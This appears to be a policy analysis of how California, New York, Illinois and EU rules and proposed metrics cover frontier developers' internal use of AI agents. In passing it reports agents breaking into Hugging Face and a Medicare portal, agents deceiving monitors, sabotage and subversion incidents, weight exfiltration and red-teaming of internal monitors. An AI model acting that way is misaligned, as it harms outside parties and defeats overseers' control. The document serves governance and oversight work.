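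Several small differences make the New York law stronger than California's on internal use. A developer that wants to report less often needs the office's agreement. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it has to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. California's annual report covers only incidents, but New York's, which starts in 2028, can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive information. The office could therefore use the report to describe trends in internal use.

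New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe one has. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer could argue that it had not discovered one until it finished its investigation. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its slow disclosure of the Medicare breach.

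According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must also register with New York's office and renew the registration every two years, which California does not require. But New York's Act has no whistleblower protections.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from models that evade oversight. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers file their summaries confidentially with the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They must report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within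 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor each year to review their compliance with the Act and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

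An auditor in Illinois could presumably check whether a developer had made the internal-use assessments its framework promised, and whether the summaries matched them. Judging the quality of those assessments is a different task, closer to what METR did at Anthropic. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report. According to Wilson Sonsini, it also sends the redacted version to the agency and the Attorney General, so the state may learn no more from the report than the public does.

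| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal use | Named | Named | Named |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
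| Independent audit | None | None | Annual from 2028 |
| State's annual reports begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

### Why Europe's coverage is disputed

The EU AI Act does not name internal use in this way. Its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. A model is the trained network, and a system is what a company builds around it, such as an agent with access to a code editor. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* describes whether a developer's own agents trigger these duties as one of the most challenging questions about the Act.

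He finds several ways Article 2 might cover internal use. The most direct relies on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its engineers in Paris an unreleased coding agent seems to do that. Companies established in the Union can also count as "deployers" of the systems they use. And the Act can apply to companies elsewhere if a system's output is used in the Union. A Californian developer's internal agent might qualify if its code ended up in a product sold in Europe, though that is a strained reading of "output".

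These routes work best for systems, whereas the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. Article 2 mentions such models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore cite Recital 97, an explanatory note at the front of the Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent needs tools and a connection to the company's code, so nearly every internal agent would meet this condition.

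The recital also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so both sides can cite it.

Opponents of coverage can also cite three provisions in the Act's articles. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model that helps build its successor fits all three.

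Supporters reply that Article 2(6) is meant for science, such as deliberately building a flawed model to study the flaw. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to develop commercial models faster should not qualify, because that is research for a product. They read Article 2(8) as covering only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end once staff start to rely on the agent for their work.

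The case that the Act covers internal use seems strongest for routine work. An agent that sorts job applications for the developer's personnel department is plainly in service, and its work is not scientific research. The case is weaker for an agent that writes training code, because the developer can describe that work as part of developing the next model, which is not yet on the market. Stix and colleagues worry most about internal use for AI research, where the Act's coverage is least certain.

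The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance another way. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and commits signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories must also protect against insider threats, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

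The chapter's incident rules cover more than the American ones. Kodama and Chen list a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. Depending on how regulators interpret "breach", the rule could cover a break-in by a developer's internal agents.

However, the European AI Office receives little else about a model that stays inside the company. Developers must send it a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. Before that, it mainly has the developer's safety framework, which describes the company's processes only at a high level. Signatories also set their own risk tiers, and Kwon and Casper warn that signatories might classify internal use as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards. The Code interprets duties under the Act but cannot extend them, so it does not settle whether the Act covers a purely internal model.

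### Three gaps, tested on three states

In their January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper argued that all the laws they studied share three gaps: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points while systems keep changing, and regulators who know far less than developers do. SB 315 had not yet become law when the paper came out.

They object that California never defines "extensive" internal use. Twenty thousand agents would surely qualify and a two-day trial by one team would not, but the developer decides the cases in between. The missing definition has a limited effect, because only the review before extensive use depends on it, and the quarterly summaries cover assessments of any internal use.

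SB 53 does not define "internal use", which is a more serious ambiguity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were working in tests or training runs. A developer could call such runs development instead of use and leave their risks out of its summaries.

The second gap arises because internal systems change quickly. A developer might assess an agent in January, then train it on the company's code and connect it to new tools every day in February. Kwon and Casper point out that each change may be too small to require a new disclosure, since the developer sets the criteria.

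New York's law has this problem too. Its quarterly summaries limit how out of date the information can get, but agent use can change a lot in three months. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents quadrupled between August and October. The office could not demand monthly summaries after such a jump, because the Act provides for a different schedule only at the developer's request.

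Still, three months is near the short end of the two-to-eleven-month lead that OpenAI's workers had over outside users. A quarterly report with the right figures would be early enough for many purposes.

The third gap, and the hardest to close, is that nobody outside the company can independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A regulator with the power to demand documents still has to know that there is something to ask about. New York's register helps identify developers but does not list their internal models. The summaries leave out the underlying test data, so officials have to trust a company's description of its systems.

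Illinois partly fixes this, since an auditor working inside the company can discover a model that no official knows about. But the developer hires the auditor, and the Act requires the audit to assess compliance, not the scale of internal use. Kwon and Casper contrast AI regulation with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. An annual audit with a redacted report provides much less information.

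### Twenty thousand agents for six months

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model that exceeds the computing threshold. On 1 January 2027, it starts using the model to run 20,000 agents that write training code and run experiments. The agents work until 30 June without incident, and the company never releases the model. The company has staff in New York and Illinois, sells older models in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. All three state laws apply.

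| Date | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2027 | Anyone who reads the framework | How the company plans to manage internal use, but not that this model exists |
| 1 January | Nobody outside the company | Nothing |
| About the end of March | A few officials in three states | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| About the end of June | The same officials | A second summary |
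| 2028 | Illinois's auditor | Whether the company has complied with the Act |
| 2028 | New York's governor and legislative leaders | Whatever the state's office considers relevant and safe to include |

If the agents run continuously, they can complete up to 5.4 million agent-workdays before the first summaries arrive. Those summaries need not include the number of agents (20,000), and the public may never learn that the model existed. The European AI Office has the company's framework, but its right to more information about this model depends on how the dispute over the AI Act is resolved.

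If the company released the model on 1 July, it would have to publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments, and the AI Office would receive a Model Report. Outsiders would learn about the model six months after the agents started, but the published report would not have to describe what the agents had done in that time.

An incident could bring information out sooner. If the company discovers on 10 March that its agents have deceived its monitoring system in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, it must tell New York and Illinois by 13 March and California by 25 March. The public might see the incident in a state's annual report in 2028, with the company's name removed. If the agents instead broke into a small firm's server without deceiving their developer or hurting anyone, the company might not have to tell any of the three states. It might have to tell the AI Office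 within five days if the Code covers the model.

If the same company had no revenue, it would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to report critical incidents and could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would no longer have to publish a framework or send any summaries, so it could run 20,000 agents for six months without informing any official.

### Compliance so far

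*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a secure online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries that was in place by August 2026. The law does not require the office to publish the summaries, count them or confirm that a particular company has filed one. In practice, a summary would become public only if the developer released it or someone leaked it. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's August risk report, which discussed the internal use of a model that customers could not buy.

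Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions to enforce the law. For internal-use summaries, the state would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, because journalists can compare a published framework with a company's public conduct but cannot check a confidential summary against a model they have never seen.

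### Federal proposals and promises

At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any state receives. It would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but Kwon and Casper note that this ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the rules with an internal model for years, and the department might never know to request information about it.

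The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break the law.

A federal law could also weaken the state rules. California and New York let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, but this does not affect the internal-use summaries. Illinois's version is broader, though according to Wilson Sonsini the federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits. Congress could override state AI laws altogether. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the quarterly summaries could end without a federal replacement.

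## What an internal-use report should contain

California, New York and Illinois require developers to summarise their assessments of internal use, but none of their laws lists the figures a summary must include. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed figures for developers to report and officials to request.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report on any model, whether or not customers can buy it, that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. A report limited to unreleased models would have missed the change in how OpenAI's staff used Codex, which was already on sale when most of them began to rely on it.

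### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues divide the contents of a report into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells and where the internal models are well ahead, such as in hacking. It would also report the internal models' scores on a few public tests of AI research skill. Outsiders could then judge how fast the company is moving, and they could guess that a variant of a public model has had similar safety training. But the answers can reveal strategy, for example by disclosing a large training run long before release. The tests also take a lot of computing power and careful setup, so Charnock and colleagues suggest new scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

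Usage covers the tasks that models do, how long they typically run without human direction (from seconds to days), and the share of changes to the company's training pipeline that a human expert reviews. These items help outsiders estimate how much damage an accident could do. Charnock and colleagues think a general public summary would do developers little harm. For example, OpenAI has already disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases, which gives rivals few details to copy. More sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted reviewers. A developer may still fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads, and Charnock and colleagues admit that no format removes this risk.

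For safety mitigations, the developer would describe its monitoring, say whether it has tried to defeat that monitoring, and report its models' scores on misalignment tests. Outside experts can use this information to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor also helps anyone who wants to evade it, including a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers publish how they train models to behave well but keep the details of specific safeguards confidential.

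Governance information includes forbidden uses, such as letting a model modify its own weights, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. The access figures matter because a few insiders could misuse a model nobody else has. Developers already publish some information of this kind. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues worry that a developer required to publish its findings might stop looking hard for problems. A developer could also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

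They recognise that developers may not answer every question, so they give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it uses
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last of these requires a number, and that number is a percentage. If people review 60% of changes, the unreviewed 40% could be 40 changes or 120,000. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active deployments but ranked it below questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking is reasonable for judging a company's safeguards, but if the report is to replace adoption figures, a regulator also needs to know the scale of the work.

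### When a new report is due

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a section in a new model's system card, because a system card would not cover work that continues between releases.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) focus more on the arrival of new models. They want a developer to write a report explaining why a model is safe whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier one internally. The report would address the same questions of means, motive and opportunity that METR used in its pilot, and apply them to both misbehaving agents and malicious employees. They would generally let a company concentrate on its most capable or riskiest model.

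This saves work, but a company can increase its exposure without a new model by giving an existing one more permissions or a new task. Charnock and colleagues would require developers to report new privileged uses even if the developers think their earlier safety argument still covers those uses.

### Measures that add to an agent count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems and whether human oversight keeps up. The table lists six that would give a regulator information that a count of agents would not.

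| Metric | What it adds to an agent count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share: computing as a percentage of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | A big training run or a change in chip prices also moves it |
| Split of computing power between activities | Whether internal agents are growing faster than service to customers | More efficient models need less computing for the same work |
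| Researchers' time | Whether people now mostly direct and check agents | Software cannot see mental effort or thinking away from the screen |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval | Approval may be a formality, or exceptions common |
| Subversion incidents | How often agents try to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Agents may evade detection |
| Defects in agents' work | Whether errors get past reviewers | Checks may catch human errors better than agents' errors |

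The capital share is easy to calculate because companies already separate computing costs from salaries for budgeting and tax. Other figures require new systems. To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen, which would raise privacy concerns.

No metric is reliable enough alone. The capital share rises both when agents replace staff and when the company trains a larger model, but the split of computing power can help distinguish the two. Comparing the computing power used by internal agents with that used by customers also helps separate automation from ordinary growth, since both may double because the company has doubled in size.

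### Two reports from an invented developer

Suppose a developer with 2,000 researchers files the following two quarterly reports. All the figures are invented.

| Item | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly public users | 40 million | 40 million |
| Time horizon of best internal model | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 1 | 4 |
| Computing for internal agents, as a percentage of computing for customers | 8% | 32% |
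| Changes to training code | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of those changes that nobody reviewed | 10% | 40% |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing agents' work | 15% | 15% |
| Agents' permission to change training code | With a person's approval | Without approval for small changes |
| Share of agent sessions monitored | 80% | 30% |
| Subversion incidents detected | 12 | 9 |
| Computing as a share of research spending | 80% | 90% |

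A trigger based on public users or test scores would not fire, because the company gained no public users and its staff used the same model in both quarters.

A regulator could set three triggers based on internal use. A developer would have to answer questions if its agent-workdays per human workday doubled within a quarter. It would have to accept an independent review if more than 25% of changes to its training code went unreviewed. It would also have to notify the regulator within two weeks if agents gained permission to change that code without approval. The developer in this example would trip all three. The permission has its own deadline because the quarterly report would reveal a permission granted in the first week of the quarter only about three months later.

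The review figures look worse in combination. The unreviewed share quadrupled, but the number of unreviewed changes rose twelvefold, from 10,000 to 120,000. People also reviewed twice as many changes as before, 180,000 instead of 90,000, in the same amount of time. Over a quarter of twelve 40-hour weeks, 15% of the researchers' time comes to

2,000 × 480 × 0.15 = 144,000 hours.

If they spent all of it on training code, they averaged 96 minutes per reviewed change in the first quarter and 48 minutes in the second.

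The incident count could mislead in the other direction. It fell by a quarter, but the company also monitored far fewer sessions. If agents misbehaved equally often in unmonitored sessions, and the monitors caught everything in the sessions they covered, the true totals were

12 / 0.8 = 15 and 9 / 0.3 = 30.

Incidents therefore doubled, but agents ran for four times as many hours, so the rate per hour halved. The agents may have become better behaved while the total danger grew. To find out how much the monitors miss, Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage work in a closed environment and records how often its monitors notice.

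Most of the rise in the capital share came from one training run, not from machines replacing people. In the first quarter, the company spent $800 million of its $1 billion research budget on computing, or 80%. In the second, it spent $1.8 billion of $2 billion, or 90%, including $900 million on the training run. Without that run, the share would have been 82%.

### Trade secrets and rivals

Some of these figures could help competitors. Chan and colleagues consider the split of computing power highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and priorities, and the capital share moderately sensitive. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals.

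Publishing only totals protects confidentiality less than it seems to when there are only a few companies. If three developers run 100,000 agents between them, the one with 30,000 knows that the other two have 70,000 combined. An average can also hide the company that matters most. If two developers leave 10% of changes unreviewed and a third leaves 40%, the average is 20%. Officials therefore need each company's figures, even if the public sees only the total.

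Delaying publication is simpler. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers immediately tell regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, and tell the public a little later. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a public description of a company's defences could help a malicious employee.

Publishing internal-use figures could intensify competition between AI developers, and so could withholding them. Charnock and colleagues fear that a developer might speed up if it learned that a competitor had moved much of its computing power to internal research. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns instead that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. Without published figures, rivals could still be alarmed by rumours of a surge, which may be exaggerated. A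 member of the team behind OpenAI's September figures was unsure enough about their effect to ask readers which of the graphs had done more harm than good.

The figures in the example seem less dangerous to publish than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic was worried about revealing what drives its speedup, and readers could learn little about that from the share of code changes that people review.

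### Gaming, cost and age

A company has a reason to keep a figure low once that figure triggers a duty. It could bundle ten small code changes into one, or count a quick glance as a review. Chan and colleagues also warn that developers might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

Using several measures makes the figures harder to manipulate. Bundling changes would not reduce the agents' running time, and counting glances as reviews would lower the average time per review. An auditor could also sample changes marked as reviewed and ask the reviewers what they had checked. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later count against them. That seems optimistic for confidential figures that nobody else can compare with the company's records. They acknowledge that verification is difficult and point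 to METR's pilot as an example of outside checks that could help.

The cost to smaller companies is easier to limit. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate it, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, the company can reuse much of the material it already prepares for system cards and regulators. The law can also exempt small developers. Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that federal safety rules should apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories.

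Legislators have to choose the threshold with internal use in mind, because a revenue test like California's misses a developer that sells nothing. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a developer that has no customers but spends that much on research.

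Metrics also go out of date as scores on public tests approach the maximum and new tools change what agents do. OpenAI notes that easily gathered figures, such as the amount of code its teams produce, are hard to interpret, while figures closer to research progress are difficult to develop and validate. A regulator will probably have to start with the easily gathered figures and replace them later. Each replacement makes it harder to compare figures over time, which a company could use to hide an unwelcome trend. Reporting the old and new metrics together for a few quarters would prevent this with little extra work.

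### Who wants a legal duty

OpenAI supports a legal requirement for developers to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its June blueprint proposes that they do so in regular transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Developers would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check them. OpenAI wants highly capable internal deployments to be among the assessors' first priorities.

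OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it wants CAISI to develop methods with developers, academics and other government agencies. Developers would therefore help design the measurements that apply to them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would also write the state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Pre-emption could end the states' quarterly summaries before CAISI has working methods.

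Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more direct proposal in October, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Public opposition to this specific duty is hard to find, but resistance to similar rules has already led California's legislators to drop public risk assessments for internal models. The Trump administration objects more broadly, and by October it had rejected calls for more oversight of AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Choosing better metrics is unlikely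 to persuade him if he thinks there is nothing to measure.

Other critics think the proposed rules are too weak. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in the summer that companies' incentives to test their models and fix problems would have to change before the risks came under control. Reporting alone may not change those incentives much, but a report that can trigger an independent review gives a company a stronger reason to keep its unreviewed share low.

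### Why reports need tests as well

In the invented reports, agents gained new permissions while the test score stayed the same. The reverse can also happen if a developer finishes a much more capable model but doesn't yet let its staff use it. An internal-use report would then show no change, but a test could show that permissions that were safe for the old model would be dangerous for the new one.

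Chan and colleagues regard capability tests as imprecise leading indicators. Many of their other metrics measure automation that has already happened, so by the time those metrics look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene.

The delay could do the most harm near full automation. If agents do 95% of research a hundred times faster than people, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 17. If they then take over the remaining 5% at the same speed, the speedup rises to 100, even though the share of automated work has risen by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues suggest that setting the direction of research could be one of the last tasks left to people, so testing how well agents do it might give earlier warning than any figure for work already done.

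On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed rules that would leave time to act on such a warning. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants developers to assess a model's risks before deploying it internally, and possibly to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. That wait would give officials time to study the test results before the agents started work, rather than learn about that work from the next quarterly report.
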